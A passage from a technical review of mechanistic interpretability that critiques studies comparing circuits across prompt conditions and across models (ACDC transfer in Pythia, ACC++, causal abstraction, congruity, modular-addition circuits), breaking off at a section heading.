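| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92.2% | 90.0% |
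| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93.1% | 90.2% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 87.9% | 85.6% |

A circuit loses only two or three points when applied to another band, even in models where the circuits share little more than a third of their edges. Circuits from repeated draws of the same band are just as interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three draws, yet each circuit did as well on another draw's test prompts as on its own.

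In Pythia-1.4b, circuits transferred better in one direction than the other, which the averages don't show. Circuits from the two lower bands scored 92.1% on the two higher ones, slightly above the 90.7% that the higher-band circuits averaged on their own prompts. In the other direction, the higher-band circuits scored 71.7% on lower-band prompts, where the lower-band circuits averaged 82.9%. Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since the circuits for rarer words contain most of the other circuits' edges plus others. That is plausible, but it also means that the circuits for common words leave out some of what the model needs for rare words.

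To find what the circuits have in common, they sorted edges by the number of conditions in which each one appeared. They call the edges present in all five conditions the universal core. The core alone keeps 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70m, but only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. Adding the edges that appear in three or four conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges that appear in a single condition add almost nothing, and about nine in ten of them appear in only one of the three draws.

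The universal core also makes sense mechanistically, because it contains a disproportionate number of previous token heads and induction heads, the pair that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* credits with copying. In Pythia-1.4b, it includes all 25 heads that attend from the last position to the word the model should copy.

Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits differ in structure as if each served its own condition, but do not differ in function. They attribute it to redundancy, since small differences in the prompts can change which of several dispensable edges ACDC keeps. A second method, EAP-IG, gives some support to this explanation. When they ranked all edges by EAP-IG score, 59–84% of the single-condition edges fell outside a circuit of the same size, compared with 20–32% of the edges in the universal core.

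One of the paper's headline figures probably does not measure what the paper says it does. The paper defines a band's specific edges as those found in one condition only, and reports that adding them to the universal core helps other bands 81–97% as much as their own. But in every model, the reported gain on the edges' own band equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, the gain is 0.756 and the gap is 0.879 − 0.124 = 0.755. Single-condition edges add almost nothing, so they cannot close that gap. The test therefore seems to have added all of the circuit's edges outside the core, including edges that several bands share. The 81–97% would then be another measure of how well whole circuits transfer. The paper's conclusion still holds, because the single-condition edges do so little on any band.

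### Swapping internal states between rare and common words

For the interchange test, suppose the right answer is "lantern" on a prompt of rare words and "house" on a prompt of common words. Researchers run the rare prompt and store the residual stream at the last position after some layer. They then run the common prompt, replace its residual stream at the same layer and position with the stored one, and let the remaining layers finish. If the output is now "lantern", those layers can use the state whether it came from rare or common words.

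At the best layer, the output followed the transplanted state at least 94% of the time for every pair of different bands in the four larger models. Swaps within a band did no better, differing by at most 0.4 percentage points. Makou and colleagues conclude that the bands' internal representations are causally interchangeable.

The location of the swap makes this result much less informative. In the three smaller models, the best layer for the swap was the last one. Only the conversion to logits follows that layer, so overwriting the state there replaces the answer itself, whatever computation produced it. In Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b, two layers remained after the swap. The experiment therefore shows that the end of the network reads out rare and common words in the same way, but it hardly tests how earlier layers found the word to copy. Swapping an intermediate result, such as what the previous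 token heads pass to the induction heads, would test that.

### Keeping a component or keeping an edge

The transfer results depend on how strictly researchers isolate a circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps normal signals only on the circuit's edges and gives every other edge its value from the altered prompt. Source-level evaluation keeps all outgoing edges of any component with at least one edge in the circuit, including edges removed during the search.

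Suppose head A sends information to heads B and C, which both write to the output. The search has kept three of the four edges and dropped the one from A to C.

| Edge | In the circuit? | Edge-level test | Source-level test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | yes | normal | normal |
| A to C | no | altered | normal |
| B to output | yes | normal | normal |
| C to output | yes | normal | normal |

B adds 2 to the logit of the right answer when it receives A's normal signal, and C adds 3. Without that signal, they add nothing. The best wrong answer has a logit of 4. In the edge-level test, C doesn't receive A's signal, so the right answer reaches only 2 and the circuit fails. The source-level test also restores the edge from A to C, which isn't in the circuit, so the right answer reaches 5 and the circuit passes.

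In the real models, the effect was largest for the universal core of Pythia-1.4b, whose score rose 85 percentage points, from 12% at edge level to about 97% at source level. In Pythia-70m the rise was 22 points. A core can have few edges and still involve many components, so restoring all their outgoing edges restores much of the network. But a core is a deliberately incomplete circuit. The full circuits in the four larger models already keep at least 80% of the model's accuracy at edge level, so source-level scoring can inflate their scores much less.

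Source-level evaluation is especially risky in transfer tests, because it can make incomplete circuits from different conditions all appear to work in every condition. It also resembles describing a circuit as a list of heads, as Merullo and colleagues did when they compared two tasks. Such a list does not specify which of a head's connections the task needs.

### Whether the tests would notice a real difference

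Finding no specialization is weak evidence that none exists unless the same procedure can detect it where it does exist. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two planted rules. The first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model has to copy the token that followed the earlier occurrence of a query token. Under the other, it has to ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training.

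Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not the memorised rule, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. These six went through the same search and transfer test as the Pythia models.

| | Same rule, different draws | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of edges | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Circuit accuracy | 99.9% | 57.7% |

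The two rules' answers were scored against each other, so guessing would give about 50%. The procedure can clearly detect separate mechanisms, but this was an easy case because one rule was in the attention heads and the other in the MLP blocks. The researchers had also excluded the one model in which the separation failed. Two mechanisms that both run through attention heads in a pretrained model could be much harder to tell apart.

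For the copying task, Makou and colleagues estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because it treats the 15 comparisons per model as independent, although they share circuits and test prompts. They detected an advantage in all five models, ranging from 1.6 to 2.9 points.

They attribute this remainder to the ablation method because it disappeared when they set the discarded edges to zero. That explanation is doubtful, since zeroing left the three largest models close to chance, where no advantage could have shown up. When they used average activations instead, the advantage in those three models grew to 5–7 points, though it was not statistically significant. A small amount of real specialization remains possible.

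A smaller replication used subject–verb agreement, with nouns drawn from different frequency bands. Given "The curtains near the scaffold", the model has to prefer "are" to "is". Across the three bands with matched word lengths, circuits again worked almost equally well on each other's prompts. They did better on prompts from their own band by 0.2 to 1.9 points, a difference that was significant only in Pythia-410m. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all the accuracy.

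The replication provides less evidence about phantom specialization than about transfer, because the circuits showed little structural specialization to explain. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated draws of the same band, and in Pythia-410m they overlapped more. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the lopsided transfer reversed in four of the five models. These results support the view that circuit size caused the lopsided transfer in the copying task. The replication did not include the interchange or source-level tests.

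Both tasks also leave out finer levels of description. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and their circuits would still transfer. A check with EAP-IG scores found tiny but consistent differences in where bands use their shared edges. The study also did not look at circuits made of learned features, so two bands could send different information along the same edge.

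The bands differ in at least one way. Researchers can convert the residual stream after each layer into logits to see when the model's prediction settles. In Pythia-1.4b, this happened about 90% of the way through the network for rare words and about 61% for very common ones. Makou and colleagues don't know why. The circuits carry out the task in both cases, so the delay may be a difference in how the same mechanism runs, but comparing edges doesn't reveal the delay.

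### One head, different signals

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) examines what passes along an edge. Its method, ACC++, traces a circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model, without using an altered prompt. It starts from the heads that directly affect the answer and works backwards, analyzing each head to find why it attended where it did.

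Before the softmax, the attention score between a destination token $d$ and a source token $s$ is $x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s$, where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are their residual streams and $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key matrices. A singular value decomposition splits this into separate channels:

$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_s)$$

Each channel $k$ pairs a direction $u_k$ at the destination with a direction $v_k$ at the source, and has strength $\sigma_k$. A signal is what one earlier component writes into one channel. ACC++ ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight and removes them, largest effect first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the procedure repeats for the heads that wrote them.

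Franco and colleagues traced IOI circuits for prompts that varied in name order and in wording (15 templates). In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families according to name order. In Pythia-160m, they fell into a larger number of small families according to wording. The "IOI circuit" that researchers extract from a mixed set of prompts may therefore be an average over several circuits.

GPT-2 small uses name mover head 9.9 for both families, but the signals that direct the head's attention differ markedly. When the repeated name comes first ("Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"), four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that an automatic labelling procedure describes as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, writes a matching feature at the last position, and 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, this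 cue doesn't help, and 9.9 receives more general signals about parallel structure.

mGPT, a multilingual model, also used many of the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts, but the signals between them were often specific to a language. Comparing only components, as Makou and colleagues did, would not show these differences.

However, the evidence for separate mechanisms is incomplete. Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits by the overlap of their edges and channels, another structural comparison, and did not run one family's circuit on the other's prompts. A language model wrote the descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the test for having a reliable description. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused the output of MLP blocks.

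The contrast in head 9.9 could also come from the same mechanism receiving different input in the two families of prompts. Wang and colleagues had found that the S-inhibition heads mainly transmit the position of the name to avoid, which is first in one family and second in the other. The signals point in partly opposing directions, so they could be two values of a single position variable.

### The same repeated text from two kinds of prompt

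Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, held the output fixed and varied how the model came to produce it. Language models that always choose the most probable next token often get stuck repeating a phrase. The researchers gave Pythia-1.4b the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written texts, and it fell into a loop on 82% of them. For each loop, they built a second prompt that contained only the repeated phrase, written twice, and that led to the same repeated text.

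After natural text, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start, but with the induced prompts the probability began much lower and rose steeply after two repetitions.

They also estimated how much each attention head promoted the next token of the loop over the strongest competing token. Heads 4.4 and 9.9 (a different head from GPT-2's 9.9) contributed in both conditions. Head 8.12 promoted repetition after natural text but suppressed it with induced prompts, while 10.2 contributed substantially only with induced prompts. After natural text, many heads each contributed a little.

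When the researchers let the model sample less probable tokens, the induced loops mostly kept the same words, at least once the prompt contained several repetitions. The natural loops continued too, but with different words. (The paper's discussion describes the induced case differently and reports that the words tend to change there as well.)

Makou and colleagues cite this study as an example of genuine specialization, but it would not meet their own standard. Mahaut and Franzon did not ablate the heads, extract circuits or run a transfer test. The two conditions also grow more alike as the loop continues. With natural text, heads 4.4 and 9.9 become strongly active only after the phrase has appeared twice, which suggests that the model's own repetitions set off the copying mechanism that the induced prompts trigger directly. The loops may therefore start differently in the two conditions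 but continue through the same mechanism.

### What would settle whether there is one mechanism or several

The decisive experiment for head 9.9 is to take its incoming signal from a prompt with one name order and insert it into a prompt with the other. If the signal is a position variable, the head should switch to the other name, and the swap should work about equally well in both directions. If the two families have separate mechanisms, the inserted signal should have little effect or work in only one direction. Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They patched the S-inhibition heads with inverted position information, and the model's preference moved towards the wrong name. That favours a single variable, but they patched the heads' whole output rather than the individual signals that ACC++ identifies.

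For repetition, researchers could ablate the heads that seem specific to each condition, as in the check on the planted rules. If there are two mechanisms, removing one group of heads should stop the natural loops but not the induced ones, and removing the other group should do the opposite. Researchers would need to remove whole groups, because backup heads can compensate when only some heads are removed. They would also need to test the first two repetitions separately from the later ones, since the mechanisms may differ only at the start.

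Even with good experiments, whether two circuits count as one mechanism can depend on which step is being described. Head 9.9 copies the name it attends to under both name orders, so researchers can treat the two families as one mechanism when describing copying, but may have to treat them as two when describing how the model finds the right name. The choice matters for interventions because blocking the copying should affect both kinds of prompt, while blocking the "second item" signal should affect only prompts in which the right name comes second.

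## Comparing circuits in different models

It is a coincidence that GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4b both have an important head 9.9. The heads in a layer all read the same residual stream and add their outputs to it, so reordering them along with their weights would not change what the network computes. Overlap scores and transfer tests therefore don't work on circuits from separately trained models unless parts are matched by something other than their index.

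### Five ways for parts to correspond

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because no two brains are the same. They match cells across brains by properties such as shape, connections and firing rate. *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (Trott, 2025) proposes five "axes of correspondence" for matching circuits across models.

- Functional: removing each circuit changes its model's behaviour in the same way. For example, Xu found that ablating S-inhibition heads lowered IOI accuracy by 33 points in Pythia 1B and by 32 in OLMo 1B.
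- Developmental: the circuits appear at similar points in training. Most Pythia models develop induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens.
- Positional: the circuits are at similar depths. GPT-2 small's name movers are in layers 9 and 10 of 12, and the heads in Pythia 1B that attend most like name movers are in layers 10 to 13 of 16.
- Relational: the parts connect to each other in similar ways. An induction head, for instance, reads what a previous token head has written.
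- Configurational: the weights themselves have a similar arrangement. Trott proposes this axis mostly on intuition and knows of no study that has tested it on induction heads.

Two heads can match on one axis and differ on another. For example, removing the apparent name movers in Pythia 1B improves performance, so they match name movers in position but not in function. Trott considers function the most important axis but gives no rule for resolving such conflicts, so a claim that two circuits correspond needs to specify the axis.

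Trott also studied the developmental axis, using previous token heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine training runs with different random seeds. Within a size, the heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run. The timing was also similar across sizes, although in larger models the heads appeared earlier, developed faster and attended more strongly to the previous token. Trott identified the heads by their attention alone, so the result shows when heads start to attend to the previous token but not what they contribute to any task.

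### One algorithm across the Pythia family

The 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues provides older evidence that circuits can correspond across model sizes. Name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the IOI task. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the same pace as Pythia-160m.

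Individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160m, head 5.9 was the main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 took it on. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with a correlation of 0.72 for IOI and 0.9 for comparing years. Matching components one to one between a small and a large model will therefore usually leave some of the large model's components unmatched, even if both models run the same algorithm.

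All these models share an architecture, dataset and training procedure. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the same consistency would appear outside the Pythia family.

### Four tasks in three models

Xu's 2026 study also varies the training data, comparing Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The tasks are IOI, comparing years, continuing a sequence (days, months or numbers) and variable binding, in which a prompt such as "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in" should continue with "Paris".

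Xu selected several groups of heads by their attention patterns, ablated each group, and compared many of the effects with those of ablating ten random sets of heads from the same layers. For each case, the table gives the group Xu identifies as the main cause and the change in accuracy in percentage points. "Task heads" are the five heads that attend most to the position that seems to matter for the task, such as the first year when comparing years.

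| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | previous token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | name movers, −18 |
| Comparing years | task heads, −69 | task heads, −1 | previous token heads, −6 |
| Continuing a sequence | task heads, −38 | task heads, −81 | previous token heads, −58 |
| Variable binding | task heads, −16 | previous token heads, −32 | previous token heads, −38 |

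Some entries are less certain than they look. In OLMo, ablating the task heads for comparing years hardly changed accuracy but reduced the logit difference by 2. OLMo's task heads for sequences are all in the first layer, where even ablating five random heads lowers accuracy by 58 points on average. For variable binding in Pythia, ablating the original task heads raised accuracy by 37 points. The −16 comes from a second selection, which excluded heads that attend mainly to the first token of the prompt.

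Xu concludes that no two of the twelve model-task pairs share the same main cause at a comparable effect size. This is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ, because effect sizes vary continuously and would rarely match even if the mechanisms were similar. Previous token heads are the main cause in five of the twelve pairs, and their effects on variable binding in OLMo and OLMoE (−32 and −38) seem fairly comparable. IOI is the only task where each of the three models has a different main cause.

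Matching labels can also hide differences. For sequences, Xu looked for heads that attend to the latest item, because earlier research had found that successor heads do this. The top heads in OLMo and OLMoE did this too, but Pythia's top head gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and 7% to the latest item.

The grid also includes only one training run of each model. In an earlier experiment with a much smaller model, Xu found that different seeds produced different induction heads. Nobody has tested whether retraining these larger models would also change the main type of head, so some of the differences in the grid may be due to chance.

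### Matching a network to an algorithm

These methods can all match heads without specifying what the heads compute. Causal abstraction, which Méloux, Maniu and colleagues used on their XOR networks, instead compares each network with an explicit algorithm, so it can match two models to the same algorithm even if their parts have nothing else in common.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines when an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network. An alignment assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of activations and a rule for translating their values into a value of the variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network only if changing some activations, running the rest of the network and translating the result always gives the same answer as changing the corresponding variable and running the rest of the algorithm.

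One of their examples is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$. It has three hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \qquad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$$

The output is $\tfrac{1}{2}(h_1+h_2+h_3)$. For 5 and 3, the neurons are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5.

Two algorithms could explain how a model returns the larger of two numbers. The first computes two variables, the sum of the numbers and the gap between them, then adds these and returns half the result. The second computes a single variable, which records which number is larger, and returns that number. Both algorithms give the correct answer on every input, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

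Run the network on 5 and 3, but replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values for 2 and 9, which are 0 and 7. The output becomes (0 + 7 + 8)/2 = 7.5. The gap algorithm predicts this, since the gap is now 7 and the sum is still 8. The flag algorithm predicts 3, because the flag now says that the second number is larger and the second number is 3. The gap algorithm is therefore a causal abstraction of the network and the flag algorithm is not. (Geiger and colleagues derive the flag algorithm from this network and present it as an abstraction, but this intervention contradicts that.)

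Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Networks also don't usually store a variable in a few neurons of its own, so researchers apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two inputs and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search trains the map so that the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

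### When almost any algorithm fits

An alignment map that is too flexible can make the wrong algorithm fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restrictions on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for interventions that use values arising from real inputs. The proof needs five conditions:

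1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so no information about the input disappears.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The steps of the algorithm fit into the network's layers in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

This works because the activations identify the input if every input produces its own pattern. A map can then compute the algorithm's variable from the input and put it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map can output activations that make the remaining layers produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only needs to preserve the input and be able to produce each answer.

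Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm for IOI has one internal variable, which records which of the two names is repeated, the first or the second. With a flexible non-linear map, this algorithm perfectly fitted even models with random weights. It also fitted the two smallest trained models, though less well, even though they never learn the task. Pythia-410m starts to learn IOI only at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy at every checkpoint, including the one before training.

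The theorem alone would be less worrying, because it shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues call this map a form of extreme overfitting. But the experiments show that researchers can learn such maps in practice, since the accuracies come from held-out examples. Not every algorithm fitted, however. On a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, an algorithm that copies the first vector stayed at about 50% accuracy with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small for this algorithm.

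Researchers usually respond by restricting the maps. With linear maps, only the fully trained Pythia-410m came close to fitting the IOI algorithm, and the fit improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy. However, this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found exceptions. They see no principled way to decide how complex the maps should be allowed to be. Researchers who trained probes to read information from activations had a similar debate and did not settle it either.

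Someone comparing two models would at least need to use the same type of map for both and check that the algorithm does not fit copies of the models with random weights. Otherwise, a finding that both models run the algorithm may be due more to the maps than to the models.

### Comparing implementations instead of algorithms

Causal abstraction also requires researchers to propose an algorithm first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two models share an interpretation without specifying what it is. If this worked, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a large one, or study a simple task in place of a complex one.

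Sun and Toneva call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes it. They consider two interpretations equivalent if both have the same implementations. Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva sample some by changing parts of a model that do not matter for the task. These changes should leave the interpretation unchanged.

Their algorithm returns a score called congruity. It starts with a hit count $s$ of 0 and repeats these steps for $n$ rounds:

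1. Make two variants of the first model, A and A′.
2. Make two variants of the second model, B and B′.
3. Add 1 to $s$ if A's representations are at least as close to those of A′ as to those of B.
4. Add 1 to $s$ if B's representations are at least as close to those of B′ as to those of A.

The score is then

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

To measure how close two variants are, researchers run both on the same inputs and record their hidden activations. They then find the linear map that best predicts the first variant's activations from the second's, and another map for the opposite direction. The distance between the variants is the larger of the two prediction errors.

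Suppose there are 100 rounds, or 200 comparisons. If the two models' variants are indistinguishable, A should be closer to A′ than to B about half the time, and likewise for B. This gives about 100 hits, so $s/n$ and the congruity are both about 1. If there are 185 hits, $s/n$ is 1.85 and the congruity is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. In that case, the variants nearly always resemble their own siblings more than the other model's variants, which suggests that the two interpretations differ.

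The formula depends only on the total number of hits, so it can miss a clear difference between the two sets of variants. Suppose the first model's variants form a tight cluster and the second model's are scattered widely around it. A is then always closer to A′, so step 3 produces 100 hits. B may always be closer to the cluster than to B′, so step 4 produces none. The total is again 100 and the congruity is 1, although the two sets are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two hit rates separately would reveal the difference.

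### What the theorems establish

Sun and Toneva define the distance between two interpretations using their sets of implementations. It is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. They prove three results that relate this distance to the similarity of the models' representations.

- An upper bound: the distance is at most the spread of the first set, plus the spread of the second, plus the distance between the two models' representations, plus some error terms.
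- A lower bound: the distance is at least the distance between the representations minus some error terms, divided by a constant that depends on how strongly a change in the circuit can change the representations.
- A result about hits: when two interpretations differ, hits should be frequent unless variants of one model are too spread out or a variant of the other model happens to have similar representations.

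The bounds hold under several conditions. The two models must give similar outputs on the task, and a small change in a circuit must cause at most a proportional change in its representations. The distance between implementations must depend only on what one can recover from the representations. For the upper bound, at least one implementation of the second interpretation must also have usable representations in the first model's architecture. Finally, a linear map must predict the output from each layer's representation, and the representation from the output, with an error of at most $\delta$. This last condition is hard to meet in early layers, because they come before the network has computed its answer.

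The upper bound is useful only if both sets have little spread. If an interpretation has very different implementations, the bound is large no matter how similar the two models look.

The lower bound seems to be empty. Write $d_{\text{interp}}$ for the distance between the interpretations, $d_{\text{repr}}$ for the distance between the representations, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ for the two models' prediction errors, $\Delta$ for the largest difference between their outputs, and $c$ for the constant. The bound is

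$$d_{\text{interp}} \geq \frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{c + 1}$$

But a lemma in the same paper proves that under these conditions $d_{\text{repr}}$ is at most $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$. The right-hand side is therefore never above zero, so the inequality adds nothing to the fact that a distance cannot be negative.

The result about hits needs another condition, because it allows a margin of any size, and a large enough margin makes both exceptions impossible. Every comparison would then have to be a hit, even between identical sets, where the expected hit rate in the paper is one half. The argument works if the distance between the two interpretations exceeds the spread of the variants by at least twice the margin.

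Sun and Toneva claim to prove that representation similarity is necessary and sufficient for characterising interpretive equivalence. Their theorems do not seem to support this, so the case for congruity depends on the experiments.

### Six programs for one task

Sun and Toneva's first experiment has a known answer. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then test it in different ways, for example by checking that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting, since ten numbers from this range with no duplicates must include every number in it.

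They compiled each program into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it. They trained each variant so that intervening on it would have the same effects as intervening on the compiled original. The variants had between two and six layers, between two and eight attention heads per layer, and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so one can hardly distinguish the programs by the models' answers alone.

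Congruity averaged 0.43 among variants of the sorting program and 0.01 between those variants and the other two programs. Sun and Toneva suggest that congruity could therefore also measure partial similarity. However, the 0.43 appears to include comparisons of each variant with itself. If those scored close to 1, the average between different variants would be only about 0.24. That is still well above 0.01, and the variants differed too much in size for similar architecture alone to explain it.

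This is good evidence that congruity works when researchers have many independently trained implementations. They do not have these for a pretrained language model.

### GPT-2 and Pythia again

For IOI, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Merullo and colleagues had found much the same circuit in GPT-2 small and medium. Tigges and colleagues had found a circuit that was consistent across the Pythia models but somewhat different from GPT-2's. Sun and Toneva therefore expected high scores within each family and low scores between the two.

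They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside its IOI circuit. For each prompt, they used the heads' outputs on the same prompt with the two names swapped. They then compared the variants' representations on 200 sentences.

Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the families. Pythia-160m and GPT-2 medium scored higher than other cross-family pairs, as did Pythia-410m and GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva do not know why, but suggest that the models' name movers may have similar representations.

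The averages match the earlier circuit studies, but a simpler explanation could also account for them. Models in the same family share their training data, vocabulary and most of their design, which could make their representations similar whatever algorithm they use. The two exceptions suggest that family is not the only influence, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the algorithm. One test would be a task that GPT-2 and Pythia solve in the same way, where congruity between the families should be high if it reflects the algorithm. Another would compare models from one family that solve a task differently.

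The variants are also much less independent than those in the permutation experiment. A and A′ are copies of one pretrained network with some heads altered, while B comes from another network. A should therefore be closer to A′ nearly every time, which would make congruity low even if both networks ran the same algorithm. The high scores within families must mean that altering the heads often moves a variant about as far from its sibling as from another model. The score therefore depends on how much the researchers alter the heads. Smaller changes would produce more hits and a lower congruity, even with the same pretrained networks.

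### Parts of speech and next-token prediction

The third experiment compares two tasks in GPT-2. In the first, the model names parts of speech from examples, so it should continue "tree: noun; run: verb; quick: adverb; fluffy:" with "adjective". In the second, it predicts the next token in 100 sentences from web text. Nobody can write down a complete algorithm for predicting text, so Sun and Toneva looked for groups of tokens whose prediction resembles the simpler task.

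Congruity with the part-of-speech task was 0.48 across all tokens. Sun and Toneva expected higher scores for tokens that depend mainly on grammar, and closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation did score higher. These differences were medium by the usual standards. Opening brackets and other punctuation scored only slightly above the overall average, and articles and prepositions did not differ from it.

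The pattern is plausible, but it is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because Sun and Toneva chose the groups by intuition and had no independent account of how GPT-2 predicts a closing bracket. The 0.48 is also hard to interpret, since it is higher than the 0.43 for programs that all sort a list and much higher than the 0.13 for two model families that solve the same task with similar kinds of heads. Scores from different experiments evidently do not share a scale, so researchers need to compare a new score with others from the same setup, such as the score for two models that certainly differ.

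### Using congruity on a new pair of models

To compare two new models, a researcher first has to know which of their parts are unimportant. Sun and Toneva point out that this is easier than finding a complete circuit, since the researcher only needs to identify individual components whose removal does not affect the behaviour. Backup heads make this risky, because two heads may each look unimportant alone, but a variant that alters both may no longer work in the same way. In the IOI experiment, Sun and Toneva avoided some of this risk by using circuits that others had already studied in detail.

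Congruity also relies on a linear measure of similarity. Two models that run the same algorithm might get a low score if one stores a variable along a straight line and the other stores it around a circle. Sun and Toneva reply that one can transform the representations before comparing them, which allows for more complex relationships. But this raises the same problem as flexible alignment maps, because a powerful enough transformation could make unrelated models look alike. In a related result, Sun and Toneva prove that if two circuits give the same outputs and each has at least one unused variable, an unrestricted translation can always turn either circuit into the other. For such circuits, being able to translate between them shows only that their outputs match.

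Even a reliable high score would not show what the two models have in common. Sun and Toneva say that the level of detail depends entirely on which changes researchers make to produce the variants. They conclude from their IOI scores that interpreting Pythia-160m is enough to understand Pythia-2.8b. But Pythia-160m lacks the duplicate token heads of the larger models, so someone who interpreted only Pythia-160m would probably get the broad algorithm right but miss one of the ways the larger model detects the repeated name.

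## When two accounts of the same kind of network conflict

Accounts of language-model circuits leave much of the network unexplained, so a disagreement between two of them may come from parts that neither covers. Disagreements about small networks trained on arithmetic are easier to settle, because researchers can run these networks on every possible input and account for most of their weights. Even so, researchers have published conflicting explanations, first of networks that add and then of networks that combine permutations. Later work has clarified much of what the rival accounts have in common.

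### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and only much later began to get the others right, a delay researchers call grokking.

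They found that the trained network turns addition into rotation. It represents a number $a$ as a point on a circle, at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. If the two inputs have the angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the network finds the point for their sum using the standard identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
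$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For each of several frequencies $w_k$, the network gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. It then adds up each candidate's scores.

Adding 3 hours to 10 on a clock face shows why the network needs more than one circle. With $k=1$, each hour is 30°. The cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.87 for 10, and 0 and 1 for 3. The angle-addition identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which is the point at 30°, or 1 o'clock. The right answer, 1 o'clock, scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. On a second circle with $k=5$, each hour is 150°. The right answer scores 1 again, but 0 and 2 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours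 and 1 for the runners-up, 3 and 11, so the lead grows from 0.13 to 1.

The modulo-113 network used five frequencies. Sums of these cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in its logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything else from the logits, the loss fell by 70%. When they deleted any one of the five frequencies, the loss rose substantially.

### The clock and the pizza

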